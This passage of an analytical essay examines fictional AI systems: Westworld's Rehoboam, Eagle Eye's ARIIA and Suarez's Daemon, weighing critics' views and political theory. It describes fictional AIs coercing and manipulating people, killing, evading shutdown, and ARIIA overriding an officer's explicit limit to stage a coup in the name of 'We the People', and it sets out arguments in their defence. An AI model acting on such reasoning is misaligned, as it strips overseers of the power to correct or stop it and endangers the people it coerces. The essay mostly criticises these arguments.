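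Caleb is one of the successes. He remembers losing his friend Francis in a military operation in Crimea, after they captured a rebel leader. In fact, both men had left the army and were working for Serac's system, which used the Rico app to pay some outliers to round up others. Solomon considers this an elegant solution. The "rebel leader" was the head of a drug company who had begun to ask questions. He warned Caleb that Rico would offer Francis money to kill him, and it did. Caleb shot Francis first, and the facility then erased the memory.

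This revelation changes the meaning of the forecast in the diner. The system had classed Caleb as unpredictable, yet it predicts how he will die a decade from now. Perhaps reconditioning made him predictable. If so, the forecast describes a man the system had already remade, who carried a false memory of his friend's death that it gave him and was shut out of work on its advice. Caleb's case therefore has at least two loops between forecast and outcome, while the toy case has one.

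Ordinary people cannot leave an arrangement they have not heard of, and outliers have even less choice. Those who resist, or who might, face capture, false memories or storage. Rehoboam is far harsher in this than Asimov's Machines, which left Vrasayana with a lesser job. Barría-Rodríguez maintains that Rehoboam contains its enemies without exterminating them. That is true of the people in storage, but Firstpost's *Westworld Season 3, Episode 7 review* notes that jobs on Rico were often disguised assassinations, and the job Francis accepted was one.

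### Whether Serac or the machine is in charge

For most of the season, Serac appears to control Rehoboam. In "The Winter Line", the second episode, he boasts that history has an author for the first time. At the start of "Genre", he orders the president of Brazil to suppress a violent movement, threatening him with a currency collapse and the loss of his office. No government can correct Rehoboam, because Serac uses it to control them all.

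Dempsey, who paid for the system, was the only person inside Incite with the standing to stop Serac. "Genre" shows their conflict in flashback. Dempsey had been glad to make a fortune from the forecasts, but Serac locked him out of the system. Dempsey then discovered the facility and the experiments on Jean-Mi. Serac told him that Jean-Mi had been using the system to plan Dempsey's murder, and that the treatment was meant to help. Dempsey was unconvinced and threatened to expose them, so Serac killed him and passed the death off as a plane crash.

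Before killing Dempsey, Serac describes rare moments in which chance leaves a person truly free. TV Obsessive quotes him calling them "little white spaces". He commits the murder in one of them. By his own account, then, the choice at this stage was his, and blaming Rehoboam for the death would understate his responsibility.

In "Crisis Theory", the eighth and final episode, Serac turns out to be taking orders from Rehoboam rather than giving them. Maeve, a host who has been working for him because he promised to reunite her with her daughter, hears whispering and realises that it comes from a hidden earpiece. Rehoboam has been using it to give Serac instructions and choose most of his words. Serac does not regard this as a defeat, since he thinks the machine's judgment is better than his own and gladly surrendered to it.

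Serac chose to submit to Rehoboam, as Odysseus chose to be tied to the mast, but Serac set no limit on his submission. Nobody else had a say, and it makes little practical difference to them whether Serac or the computer makes the final decisions. By Pettit's standard they live under a master in both cases. The earpiece changes who that master is, and it may also change how far the machine counts as one. A tool that Serac consults is hardly an agent with power over people, but a system that directs its owner, plans against its enemies and speaks through him comes close.

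Doux Reviews' *Westworld* (2020) goes further and argues that by the finale Rehoboam puts removing threats to itself ahead of helping anyone. Susan Calvin found the same priority reassuring in Asimov's Machines, but they, unlike Rehoboam, had the First Law.

Rehoboam can be shut down. Serac connects Dolores to it to search her memory, and a program from Solomon, hidden in her mind, transfers control to Caleb. He orders Rehoboam to erase itself, and it does. The shutdown takes an android's death, a break-in and the help of an older computer, so it is a poor way for citizens to challenge a decision about their lives.

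### The case for Rehoboam

Serac and his brother were outside Paris when it burned, so he has seen the kind of destruction he fears. In "The Mother of Exiles", he describes how men in protective suits waved them away from the ruins of their home. The Daily Dot's *In episode 4, ‘Westworld’ pulls off a heist and delivers some answers* connects this account to a promotional video for the season, which dates the destruction to October 2025 and attributes it to a "Thermonuclear Incident". Losing the city to human judgment gave the brothers some reason to want something better in charge.

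If Solomon is right, crime, hunger and want fell across the world after the programme against outliers began. Those are enormous benefits, and a utilitarian cannot dismiss them just because the methods were ugly. Barría-Rodríguez adds that roughly half of humanity finds no bad news in Rehoboam's files on them. These people had work, families and futures under Rehoboam, and Dolores does not ask them before she brings it down.

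The events that follow seem to vindicate Serac. In "Genre" Dolores obtains a key to the system from Dempsey's son, Liam, who warns her that people will die if she opens the files. An ally sends everyone in the world their own file. The next episode, "Decoherence", briefly shows the riots, looting, killings, other deaths and stock-market crash that result. In the finale Serac produces a forecast of what will happen without Rehoboam's guidance. According to Doux Reviews' summary, disasters will reduce the population over the next 25 to 70 years, and humanity will be extinct in little more than a century.

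The disorder is weak evidence of what a world without Rehoboam would be like. Billions of people learned on a single day that a company had been running their lives, and many also learned how it had judged them and when it expected them to die. That would destabilize almost any society. Dolores chose this method because she wanted to start a revolution. A government that wanted to dismantle the system could have done so in stages, ending the secret uses first and giving people their forecasts with someone on hand to help.

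Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Review* reports another argument, that Rehoboam had predicted disclosure would cause the extinction Serac feared. If that were so, Henry Sidgwick's defence of secrecy would apply, though the plan would fail Immanuel Kant's publicity test. Acting on the prediction also helps make it true. The longer Incite hides the system and restricts people's lives on its advice, the angrier they will be when they find out, which gives Incite more reason to keep hiding it.

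The extinction forecast is harder to judge, because it comes from the machine whose survival depends on it. Solomon admits that when its projections failed to fit the outliers, its makers altered people to suit the model. The forecast could still be true. Paris burned before Rehoboam existed, and the fourth season, set seven years later, is bleak. *Review of Westworld, season 4* (Meinecke, 2023) describes how Charlotte Hale, a host who began as a copy of Dolores, tries to build a perfect world for hosts at the expense of humans. Because a host is responsible for this, it doesn't prove that people left to themselves would have destroyed one another.

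The most helpful comparison would be with public, conditional forecasts, which would tell Caleb how he is likely to do with a job and without one. No one in the season tries this. Serac offers a choice between secret guidance and extinction, and Dolores offers freedom with the machine erased. Good forecasts that people could read and contest might have saved many of the lives Serac cares about without putting anyone in storage.

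### Three scenes that settle the verdict

The record of events leaves room for argument. Three scenes leave much less.

The audience learns what Rehoboam does from its effect on one likeable man, Caleb, in the diner scene of "The Absence of Field". Dolores has brought him to the place where his mother abandoned him, and she reads back what he said there as a child. The A.V. Club's review praised the editing of this scene. By the time Dolores explains the forecast, viewers have already felt how intrusive the system is, but they do not see anyone whose life it has saved. SlashFilm's reviewer saw no downside to bringing Incite down after watching the episode, and the season had hardly shown one by then.

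In "Genre", Serac narrates Rehoboam's history to the machine itself, speaking of Paris and of creating order. His reasons are serious, but viewers hear them over images of the people he caged, including his brother, and his murder of Dempsey. Den of Geek called the origin story beautifully written. The A.V. Club's *Westworld spends some time with the man behind the machine* called the flashbacks airless and said they had the dramatic value of an encyclopedia summary.

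Later in the same episode, the passengers on an underground train receive their files. They read how the system assesses their character and their relatives, whether it will let them marry, and how their lives will probably end. Their distress is easy to understand without a theory of domination. The A.V. Club's critic was unmoved by this scene too, because the passengers are strangers to the audience and the script then has them "go crazy, more or less". The critic asked why anyone should mind if humanity ends, if that is how people behave. The scene was supposed to turn viewers against the machine, but it came close to persuading this critic that Serac was right.

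The critic at Doux Reviews had thought the season ambiguous about how wrong Serac was. The finale removed the critic's doubt by revealing that Serac was taking orders from Rehoboam through an earpiece, and from then on the critic was for Dolores. The discovery shows who gave the orders, but it adds nothing to what the machine has done to Caleb, the outliers or the people on the train. A viewer who had forgiven a man for those acts and condemned a computer for the same ones would need to explain why.

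### What critics and the makers made of it

Nolan intended the season as a warning. He said in Entertainment Weekly's *Westworld showrunner* that it follows technology's present path thirty years into the future, and that the path is dangerous. He was thinking of recommendation systems and social media. He agreed with the interviewer that the theme is technology both predicting and shaping behavior, and added that each feeds the other. He said that charting a course through life's chaos is good in many ways, but a little frightening. He thought people remained calm about such systems only because they could see that the systems did not yet work very well.

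Nolan also explained why the season needed Caleb. The earlier seasons had mostly taken the hosts' side, and he and Joy wanted someone who could show humanity at its best. They made this choice for sympathy as much as plot, which helps explain why the series presents the system's victims through a kind and thoughtful man, though outliers also include killers. In The Independent's *Aaron Paul, class war and Common People* (2020), Nolan said the move to the real world had been planned since the first pitch. In *Person of Interest*, he had already written about machines that watch everyone, and some viewers complained that he was repeating himself.

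Faucheux (2021), in *Westworld, Seasons 2-3*, likes the season but gives the harshest reading of Rehoboam, describing it as eugenic population control that exists to get the most labour out of people. In this reading, Dolores is a revolutionary trying to free them from it. The bans on having children and Solomon's remark about outliers' offspring support the strong word "eugenic". Faucheux finds Serac's motives cartoonish and thinks his childhood loss of Paris does too little to make him believable. That judgment matters to the moral argument because most of the case for Rehoboam depends on that loss being convincing.

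Other critics took Serac more seriously. Hypable compared him with Adrian Veidt, the villain of *Watchmen* who commits an atrocity to unite the world, and found him interesting because he believes he is right. The Spool, writing in the first spring of the Covid pandemic, admitted to understanding the urge to impose the common good on people jogging without masks. In its review of "Genre", Doux Reviews (2020) accepted that Serac meant well but sided with Dempsey, who, though greedy, saw that nobody has the right to control everyone's fate.

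The *Atenea* study is the most sustained defence of Serac's point of view. Barría-Rodríguez reads him through Thomas Hobbes, Edmund Burke, Joseph de Maistre and the American founders, who believed in different ways that people who cannot restrain themselves need outside restraint. The bargain of obedience in return for protection comes from Hobbes. The idea of setting one interest against another comes from James Madison, and Barría-Rodríguez sees it in the use of outliers to control outliers. On this reading, Serac is not a utopian, because he promises only to prevent collapse, not to end suffering or inequality, and Rehoboam is the ultimate machine of counter-revolution.

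Barría-Rodríguez also sees the difficulty in calling it conservative. Since Burke, conservatives have distrusted rational plans imposed from above because they believe knowledge is scattered through society and no single mind can hold it. Rehoboam is such a plan. A follower of Burke would be unlikely to have built it, but might prefer to leave it running once it existed for fear of what removing it would do. Madison also meant his checks to restrain rulers as well as the crowd, and Serac's arrangement places no checks on him.

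Barría-Rodríguez takes the erasure of Rehoboam at the end as confirmation that humanity heads for collapse without paternalism, visible or not. The finale doesn't confirm this, because it ends with only burning buildings and the machine's own forecast. Barría-Rodríguez also asks whether the system's failures and agitators have any right to destroy an order in which they play only a marginal part. That question assumes that they would have failed even without the system. In the toy case, 80 of the hundred refused men end up without steady work, and half of those 80 would have had it if someone had hired them.

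## Recording what ARIIA does in Eagle Eye

ARIIA (Autonomous Reconnaissance Intelligence Integration Analyst), the secret Pentagon computer in *Eagle Eye*, telephones people, gives them orders and threatens to kill someone if they refuse. Rehoboam, by contrast, did much of its harm by advising employers to turn people away. The Defense Department built ARIIA to gather intelligence and give advice, and is still testing it when the film begins. Ethan Shaw, an Air Force lieutenant, is one of the officers who monitor it.

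### From good advice to a coup

The story starts with a planned strike on a man in Balochistan who may be a terrorist. The identification is 51% certain, according to The Washington Times (2008). ARIIA recommends calling off the strike, and the defense secretary, George Callister, agrees. The president orders it anyway. The strike hits a funeral, as the critic Anton Bitel notes in *Eagle Eye* (2008), and Americans die in the reprisals.

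ARIIA concludes that the executive branch has become a danger to the people it is meant to protect, and that removing it will prevent more deaths. It claims to act for "We the People" and cites the Declaration of Independence, which asserts the people's right to alter or abolish a government that destroys the ends it exists to serve. Operation Guillotine is a military exercise that rehearses how the government would continue after losing everyone in line for the presidency. ARIIA plans to carry it out for real by bombing the State of the Union address. Callister, who will be elsewhere as the designated survivor, would then become president.

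ARIIA was right about the strike, even judged only by what was known at the time. Everyone in the command room knew before anybody retaliated that the odds of killing the wrong man were almost even.

The next step in ARIIA's argument is much weaker. One reckless order is evidence of a bad president, but the colonists accepted that governments should not be changed for "light and transient causes", and they complained of "a long train of abuses". ARIIA's bomb would also kill members of Congress who had no say in the order. ARIIA spares Callister and would make him president because he agreed with its recommendation.

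The appeal to the people is the worst part of the argument. The Declaration bases a government's powers on the consent of the governed and reserves the right to abolish it for the people. ARIIA is not one of them, and none of them asked it to act. The Declaration also doesn't grant legal powers. *The Declaration of Independence, Annotated* (Jefferson and Sandefur, 2005) quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that it is "not a legal prescription conferring powers upon the courts," and it is hard to see how the Declaration could give more power to a computer that the Pentagon is still testing.

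A defender of ARIIA could answer, with some force, that revolutionaries rarely hold a vote first, and that any complaint about the president made through the chain of command would have gone to the president himself. But colonial assemblies and conventions had sent the delegates of 1776 to Philadelphia, and the delegates published their reasons, so other colonists could disown them. ARIIA publishes nothing, though it controls "just about every digital signboard in America", according to CertMag's *CCNMA*. It could have used them to show the whole country how the president came to order the strike, and Congress could then have impeached him, or voters could have removed him. ARIIA could also have refused to help with the next strike.

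ARIIA goes from advising to usurping in a short exchange with Ethan, which a user of MovieQuotes (2013) transcribed. Ethan tells ARIIA that it does "not have permission to exceed your authority and act independently", and asks if it understands. It replies with the line from the Declaration. Until then it had given advice, seen the president reject it and judged the president dangerous, all of which an adviser may do. Now it treats a legitimate refusal as an obstacle. Its argument also leaves nobody entitled to refuse, because any official who objects belongs to the government it has condemned. ARIIA has not yet killed anyone at this point, so its coup would have been usurpation even without bloodshed.

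### Threats with a hidden purpose

Ethan uses his biometric data to lock ARIIA out of Operation Guillotine, and ARIIA kills him in a car crash. To open the lock, it still needs his identical twin, Jerry, a college dropout who works in a copy shop. Jerry comes home from the funeral to find a large sum in his bank account and his apartment full of guns and bomb-making materials. A woman's voice on the phone warns him that the FBI is coming and tells him to run. He doesn't believe her, and agents arrest him. ARIIA then breaks him out and sends him to Rachel Holloman, a single mother whose young son, Sam, is on a train to Washington with his school band. ARIIA threatens to kill Sam if Rachel disobeys.

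The voice addresses Jerry as a recruit, telling him, "You have been activated. Your compliance is vital" (quoted on Movie Mistakes' *Eagle Eye* page). ARIIA later says that the Constitution allows it to enlist civilians for the national defense. But the Constitution gives Congress the powers to raise armies and call out the militia, so ARIIA is again claiming authority that belongs to someone else.

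ARIIA moves Jerry and Rachel along by changing traffic lights, working cranes and calling them on strangers' phones. When Ranim Khalid, a shop owner it has also been using, runs away, it kills him by dropping a power line on him. A viewer on Movie Mistakes takes his death as a warning to Jerry and Rachel, who obey closely from then on. Other people die in the car chases. When an interviewer from the film site CHUD asked about these deaths, the director, D. J. Caruso, said they had a purpose, as part of "a bigger plan where you have to sacrifice people."

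Jerry and Rachel know that somebody is forcing them, but for much of the film they don't know who. Even after ARIIA reveals itself, it hides the purpose of their obedience. A gem cutter has shaped an explosive crystal and set it in a necklace, and another man has fitted the trigger inside Sam's trumpet. ARIIA has Rachel wear the necklace to the State of the Union and reroutes the school band to play there. Rachel has obeyed ARIIA to save Sam, and in doing so she carries the bomb into the room where he is about to perform.

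ARIIA both coerces and manipulates Rachel by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's test, because it threatens her son and misleads her about what obeying will do to him.

The band's change of venue is the only steering in the film that Asimov's Machines might have tried. Nobody threatens the children, and an invitation to play for the president would look like an honour, though it would also have killed them.

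ARIIA claims to serve Americans in general. It offers Jerry and Rachel nothing except relief from its own threats, so its treatment of them is not paternalistic. Its plan for the country is closer to paternalism, because it would override the voters' choice of government for their own good. It is impossible to tell whether they would be better off. ARIIA expects fewer deaths under Callister, but it does not account for what might happen in a country that loses its government in one evening.

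Ethan's lock holds ARIIA back until ARIIA uses Jerry, Ethan's identical twin, to override it. After that, only force can stop ARIIA. Zoe Perez, an Air Force investigator, and Major William Bowman wreck the computer, but only after it has sent the order to proceed. Thomas Morgan, the FBI agent who had been hunting Jerry, dies stopping an armed drone. Jerry gets into the House chamber and fires a pistol into the air to break up the concert. The Secret Service shoots him, but he survives.

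The film is a weak test of how audiences judge gentle steering because it contains so much violence. A better test would be a film in which ARIIA slipped true reports about the strike into voters' news until the president lost the next election. No one would die or find out about the steering, and viewers would probably disagree about whether ARIIA had done wrong.

### How Multivac became ARIIA

SlashFilm's *This Forgotten Shia LaBeouf Thriller Was Inspired By An Isaac Asimov Story* traces the film to Asimov's 1958 story "All the Troubles of the World". In 2008, the film's makers described its origins differently. Dan McDermott, who wrote the first script, called it "an original idea by Steven Spielberg" in the Los Angeles Times' *The double life of a studio exec turned screenwriter* (2008). Robert Orci, a writer and producer, told CHUD that Spielberg started from the idea of the world turning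 against you once everything in it is connected. In a production article, *Eagle Eye*, Orci's partner, Alex Kurtzman, recalled that Spielberg wanted audiences frightened enough to switch off their phones as they left. None of the three mentioned Asimov, and the plots are better evidence of a connection.

Multivac, the computer in Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World*, fills Washington and directs the world's economy. Everyone over eighteen reports their most private thoughts to it. In return, anyone may ask it about a personal problem and get an answer. Each day it also lists the crimes people are likely to commit so that officers can prevent them. None of this is secret. One day it reports a 12.3% chance of a crime so grave that two officials, Ali Othman and Rafe Leemy, hide it from their chairman. The suspect is Joseph Manners, a mild man who swears he is planning nothing. The officials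 have him watched and confined to his house, and the figure rises to 17.3%. After they arrest him, it reaches 22.4%.

Manners's sixteen-year-old son, Ben, goes to a public booth and asks Multivac how to help his father. It prints directions that take him past the guards in Washington to a lever inside the computer. Pulling the lever at the right moment would burn out so many circuits that repairs would take a month, and the government and economy would collapse in the meantime. Officers seize Ben before he can pull it. Multivac keeps children's records in their fathers' files, so its warning about Manners had also covered Ben. The intended victim was Multivac itself, which had accused Manners so that his arrest would send Ben to the booth. Like the forecast about Caleb, the warning could bring about what it predicted, but in this case the machine intended that result.

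Multivac manipulates Ben, in the strict sense, by exploiting his complete trust in it and his love for his father. It makes no threats. It is still a beginner at deceit, because it cannot avoid reporting that the danger is rising or keeping a record of what it told Ben, and the officers use that record to catch him. Othman expects it to learn deceit with practice. He believes that fifty years of carrying humanity's troubles have exhausted it. To check, he asks what it wants most, and it answers, "I want to die."

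Multivac picks Ben because he looks exactly like a page who can enter the computer unchallenged, and ARIIA picks Jerry because he is Ethan's double. Both machines frame an innocent man and use a lookalike to get through the security around their own workings. The plot is unusual enough that borrowing is likely, whatever the film's makers remembered in 2008.

A computer worn out by its work invites pity, and Spielberg wanted technology that people would fear, so the writers replaced its motive with a reason to hunt people. In the third draft of the screenplay, Glenn and Wright's *Eagle Eye* (2006), a computer called ERICA has four protocols that require it to protect the United States, its allies and the chain of command, and to eliminate threats by any means necessary. A raid in Riyadh kills a Shia moderate by mistake and sets off unrest that endangers Americans. ERICA then counts the leaders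 responsible as a threat and sets out to delete the protocol that protects them. A technician explains that it is "protecting us from ourselves." In this version Callister recommended the raid, and ERICA kills him by dropping his elevator down its shaft.

ERICA has two conflicting instructions and removes one. For the finished film, the writers gave the machine a political argument and strengthened its case by having it oppose the strike beforehand. They also changed Callister from a culprit into a dissenter, so that the machine had someone to put in power. Multivac wanted to stop looking after humanity, while ARIIA wants to decide who governs. SlashFilm regrets the loss of the machine's existential crisis.

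### What critics objected to

On Rotten Tomatoes, 27% of 181 critics and 62% of audiences approved of *Eagle Eye*. Critics disliked its implausible plot and its style. Roger Ebert thought the film was trying to be a video game. *The Washington Times* called it silly but praised the cast.

Christianity Today's reviewer found the plot implausible because ARIIA had far easier ways to kill its targets. ARIIA needed Jerry to undo Ethan's lock, but it had no comparable need for Rachel, her son or an exploding necklace. Even someone who accepted ARIIA's aim could therefore condemn it for terrorising people unnecessarily.

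Moria Reviews complained that the film never argues for or against surveillance and ends with a vague line about protections of liberty becoming threats to it. *Eagle Eye* (2024), an article from Purdue's cybersecurity programme cyberTAP, describes ARIIA as so devoted to the Constitution that it would bring down the country's leaders. This description accepts ARIIA's account of itself too readily, since the Constitution provides for removing leaders through impeachment and elections.

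None of these critics defended ARIIA. Bitel came closest to disputing the film's verdict, complaining that the ending lets viewers forget what the president did and feel glad to see him back at work. A contributor to TV Tropes also counts his staying in office as the bitter part of the ending. At the end of the film, Callister recommends that nobody build another ARIIA and the heroes receive awards, but the president is not punished for ordering the strike.

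## Recording what the Daemon does, and why the sequel judges it differently

Unlike *Eagle Eye*, Daniel Suarez's two novels end with acceptance of the machine. The program kills thousands of people and ruins a detective, Pete Sebeck, but near the end of *Freedom™* (2010) Sebeck decides that it is no threat and accepts the world it has made. Readers of *Daemon* (2006) had little reason to expect this, because in that book the program is mostly a killer that nobody can catch.

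### How a dead man's program works

Matthew Sobol, the chief technology officer of a company that makes online games, dies of brain cancer as *Daemon* opens. In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts when certain conditions are met. Sobol has left one that watches the news for his obituary. When it appears, the program kills Joseph Pavlos and Chopra Singh, two programmers who had helped write it without knowing what it was for. When police and federal agents try to take Sobol's estate, its automated defences kill dozens of them.

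Suarez calls the Daemon a "human-manipulation engine" in an interview with the journalist Frank Rieger that appears on P2P Foundation's *Daemon* page. He says it is at heart a logic tree, a branching set of instructions in which each event leads to the next step. It starts with three goals: to infect company networks, to find human followers through consumer data and social networks, and to manage what they do. It gives a follower a task, with a reward for doing it or a threat for refusing, then scans public newsfeeds for signs that the task is done.

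According to Suarez, the Daemon never understands the events it monitors and relies on people to see and hear for it. *Episode Sixty Four* (2014), an issue of Dan Hon's newsletter Things That Caught My Attention, likens the early Daemon to a very elaborate if-this-then-that recipe that passes for an artificial intelligence or for Sobol's uploaded mind. Hon finds its news reading perhaps the hardest part to believe, because it never produces a false positive. A real program that matched keywords could easily mistake an article about an old siege for a report of a new one and trigger the wrong instruction.

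Suarez knew this. He told Rieger that he had written scenes in which the Daemon made errors or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop, but cut them because they distracted from the story. He also accepted that such a failure might kill the follower. Leaving out these failures and the deaths they could cause makes the Daemon look like a more dependable ruler than Suarez thinks it would be.

The Daemon mostly plays recordings that Sobol made before he died, whereas ARIIA argues with the officer who monitors it and Rehoboam tells its owner what to say. Giguère (2013) writes in *A New Hegemonic Hope* that the Daemon has "no subjective presence", despite the carnage it causes. It might still count as an agent under Philip Pettit's generous definition. But Pettit also requires that whoever dominates people be aware of having power over them, and a program that cannot understand a news report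 is hardly aware of that.

The Daemon is closer to an enormous last will and testament. Sobol chose its aims and methods, and he is dead, so nobody can persuade him, bargain with him or put him on trial. The people who carry out its tasks can still answer for what they do.

### Murder, blackmail and a false execution

Many of the Daemon's first followers come from Sobol's games, where hidden scripts look for players with useful skills and certain personality traits. One is Brian Gragg, an identity thief who has let his partner die in his place. Security Boulevard's *Book Review* (2014) describes the Daemon's test for him, in which he must break into a remote building's network using only his hacking skills. *From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), a study of both novels, quotes Sobol then telling him that society threw him away but that he has promise. Gragg takes the name Loki and becomes one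 of the Daemon's most powerful operatives.

The Daemon gives other recruits what they need most. It arranges the release of Charles Mosely, a convicted killer, then finds his missing son and places the boy with people who will raise him. Anji Anderson, a television reporter who has just lost her job, earns more than ever as a consultant who spreads the stories the Daemon needs. These are offers, and the recruits can see roughly what they are accepting. But because the Daemon picks people by their records, it can offer each of them what they would find hardest to refuse.

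The Daemon infects the networks of thousands of companies, and Sobol tells their executives in a video that it now runs their computer systems. He says business will continue as before, but if they contact the authorities, the Daemon will erase all their company's data. Security Boulevard's reviewer adds that companies that comply pay a small share of their revenue, and that many refuse and lose everything, including their backups. The executives understand their position, but the public doesn't know who is running these firms. The Daemon has a similar arrangement with criminal gangs. It wipes out the trade in child pornography and takes protection money from the gangs it allows to survive.

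Sebeck, a Californian detective who knows little about computers, is the first to investigate Pavlos's death. The Daemon plants evidence that Sebeck masterminded the killings, and most of the press and the government then dismiss the program as a hoax. Intelligence officials later work out that he is innocent but let his execution go ahead, to keep up the hoax story and protect the infected companies from reprisal. The Daemon fakes his death by lethal injection, and he wakes to find that it has a task for him.

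Asimov's Machines discredited the engineer Villafranca in much the same way, but he lost only his post, while Sebeck loses his name, his family and nearly his life. Readers never meet Villafranca, but they spend most of Suarez's novel with Sebeck and know throughout that he is innocent. The officials who were willing to let him die deserve much of the blame, though they were able to sacrifice him only because the Daemon had framed him.

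Late in the first novel, the Daemon has its followers murder thousands of spammers around the world. Hon describes the method as choreography, with the program directing tens or even hundreds of people at once to deliver and assemble the parts of a weapon. pheloniusfriar (2022), in *Book Report*, calls people used this way the Daemon's "effectors", the parts of a machine that act on the world. A person who carries one component across a street may have little idea what it is for, which makes it easy to get many people to take part in a killing.

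After the Daemon has the spammers killed, the volume of spam reaching internet providers falls by 80%. The political theorist Kevin Carson, whose review is also on the P2P Foundation page, counts these murders among the more "gratifying" episodes. He is joking, at least partly, but the joke depends on who the victims are. Sending junk email is a nuisance and often a fraud, but no country executes people for it. The scene would be much harder to enjoy if the Daemon had killed thousands of telephone salesmen or parking attendants. Suarez thus starts giving readers reasons to cheer the Daemon well before the sequel.

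Nobody in the first novel finds a way to stop the Daemon, which has many copies of its parts and no central core. Natalie Philips, the government code-breaker who leads the hunt for it, warns that it is "answerable to no one and has no fear of punishment". Her warning is almost identical to Pettit's complaint about unchecked power, though she is thinking of a security threat. Loki gets into her team's headquarters and kills most of the people there.

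Sobol explains his reasons at length only near the end. He believes that civilisation has become so efficient, and so brittle, that it is about to fail. He says that tens of millions of people will die if the Daemon wins, and billions if it loses. A utilitarian who believed those figures would have to take the Daemon seriously even at its worst. But the figures come from Sobol himself, and they justify everything he has already done.

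### Towns, votes and killings in the second novel

*Freedom™* begins with more killing, as the Daemon goes after dozens of financial executives and hedge fund managers. In one scene, armed, riderless motorcycles fight their way into a fortified compound and hack a billionaire to death in his safe room.

In Suarez's sequel, the Daemon's followers belong to a private network called the darknet, and they wear glasses that lay its information over whatever they are looking at. The glasses show each member's data above their head, including a reputation score based on other members' ratings. Each member also has a level, on a scale of two hundred, that determines which powers they can use. Millions of ordinary people have by now joined the misfits and criminals of the first book, and many live in largely self-sufficient communities the followers have built, called holons.

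Greeley, in Iowa, is one of these. Its workshops make parts from plans on the darknet, and the farms around it supply its food. One farmer now grazes his cattle on prairie grass instead of feeding them corn. His chickens follow the cattle and fertilise the ground, and two wind turbines supply his power. Elsewhere, Sebeck visits a solar installation that will produce electricity and fresh water. He objects that the place already has water, and his guide replies that the members are planning for shortages decades away.

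The members also run much of the system. Suarez told Rieger that followers who gained power began to issue their own tasks, which extended the logic tree. Once they numbered in the millions, the Daemon was no longer what Sobol had designed, and it measured success by their votes. This Week at the Library's *Freedom™* (2019), a blog review, also describes members guiding the new society's goals. The members' role is the best argument for the sequel's kinder verdict, because it changes who holds the power.

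The argument has limits. In the same interview, Suarez said the system will kill anyone who tries to wreck it. Members can vote on what the Daemon does next, but a member who thought it shouldn't exist would risk death by acting on that view. People outside the darknet have no vote, although its attacks on companies affect their jobs and savings. Most of them still believe the Daemon is a hoax.

The reputation scores also have both benefits and drawbacks. Unlike Caleb in *Westworld*, darknet members can see their own scores and everyone else's, which float over each person's head. But any acquaintance can lower a member's score, which gives members a reason to keep acquaintances pleased and may make Pettit's eyeball test hard to pass.

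The scores do restrain Loki. He has become the most powerful operative, commanding packs of the armed motorcycles, and other members fear and dislike him. The Major, a covert agent fighting the Daemon for large corporations, captures and tortures him. After his rescue, Loki attacks the corporations' base, Sky Ranch, and kills civilians as well as guards. Members across the network mark him down. An avatar of Roy Merritt, an FBI agent who died chasing Loki and became a folk hero on the darknet, asks him to stop. When he refuses, the avatar cuts his level to 10, removing nearly all his power. Other members then reach out to help him.

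Here the people around a powerful man hold him to account without having to kill him. In *Westworld*, nobody does this to Serac until someone destroys his machine. However, the members act only once Loki is already killing civilians, and his bad reputation has not kept him from commanding an army. Loki is also only an operative, so restraining him doesn't show whether they could restrain the program if it turned on them.

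### Sebeck's verdict

Sebeck spends the second novel on a quest he did not choose. His task, set by Sobol's avatar and quoted by Giguère, is to "justify the freedom of humanity". A glowing line that he can see only through his glasses leads him across the country while the whole darknet watches. He sees the holons and the private armies that come to destroy them. The Major offers him his old life as a detective, husband and father in return for information, but he refuses. The line ends at a cemetery in Texas, where Sobol's avatar describes a world in which everyone is equal, and Sebeck decides in its favour. His estranged son sends him a message of forgiveness, and he goes home.

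Sebeck has more reason than anyone to hate the Daemon, so his approval carries weight with readers, but it is poor evidence. The Daemon picked him as judge, took away the life he might have gone back to, and laid out the route on which he formed his impressions. A reader on Goodreads' *Freedom™* page calls the result "pretty much predetermined", because Loki is the only darknet character who opposes freedom.

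The task is also objectionable. If people must prove to a program that they deserve to be free, they are free only by its permission, like the slave with the kind master. Passing the test would change this only if the Daemon then lost the power to take that freedom back. The members' votes are a step towards that, but the Daemon also kills anyone who tries to wreck it, which is a large step back.

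### What changed between the books

Suarez planned the reversal from the start. In *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, published by Techland, *Time* magazine's technology site, he said he wanted readers to first see "a horrible, scary villain". In the second book they would notice other villains who were leading everyone to disaster, and would have to ask whether that made the Daemon good or merely neutral. He had always thought of the two novels as one. By early 2004 he had 1,135 pages, which he split into two books because a self-published novel that long would be very hard to sell.

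Suarez finished the second half much later, after real bank collapses had overtaken parts of his plot. In *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (Kuhr, 2015), he said he travelled around the Midwest for months in 2008 to see how people were coping. The reversal therefore predates the financial crisis, but readers first saw it in January 2010, when many had fresh reasons to resent financiers.

The seven questions show how far the Daemon's conduct changes as well.

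| Question | *Daemon* | *Freedom™* |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests does it serve? | Humanity's, according to Sobol; its victims get nothing | Its members' as well, and visibly so |
| By what means does it act? | Murder, blackmail, false evidence and rewards | Murder and threats continue, alongside shared work, status and tools |
| What do the steered people know? | Recruits and executives know part of it; the public believes in a hoax | Members can see ratings and powers; most outsiders still believe in a hoax |
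| Can they leave? | Companies cannot without losing their data, and Sebeck cannot at all | Most members join by choice, but the economy outside is collapsing |
| Who can correct or stop it? | Nobody | Members can redirect it and demote an operative; trying to wreck it means death |
| What happens to those who resist? | It kills, ruins or frames them | It kills or ruins them, though Loki loses only his rank |
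| What results? | Thousands of deaths, less spam and the end of one vile trade | More deaths, and towns with food, power and work |

Other changes make the Daemon look better without altering anything it does. The clearest is that it now has a worse enemy. Corporations send private armies against Greeley and other towns, and the Major orders his men to put Sebeck through a wood chipper. His ally General Johnston plans to let the Daemon destroy most of the world's companies and to seize control in the chaos. Having a worse enemy matters for the last of the seven questions, since an imperfect system may be much better than the one that would replace it. But it is irrelevant to the killings of Pavlos and Singh, whom the Daemon killed because they knew too much about how it worked.

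The comparison with life outside the darknet is also less fair than it looks, because the Daemon may have helped cause the hardship its towns rescue people from. One Goodreads reviewer says it deliberately made the economic crisis worse.

The people who benefit are also more sympathetic. The Daemon rewards Gragg in the first book, but in the second it helps Hank Fossen, a third-generation farmer. A seed company has planted its own crop on his land so it can sue him for using it. His daughter Jenna, who has joined the darknet, promises that the lawsuit will go away because the family now has "level 4 legal protection". A secret network that can make a court case disappear should worry anyone, and it would worry readers if Gragg were the defendant. Fossen later dies defending Greeley.

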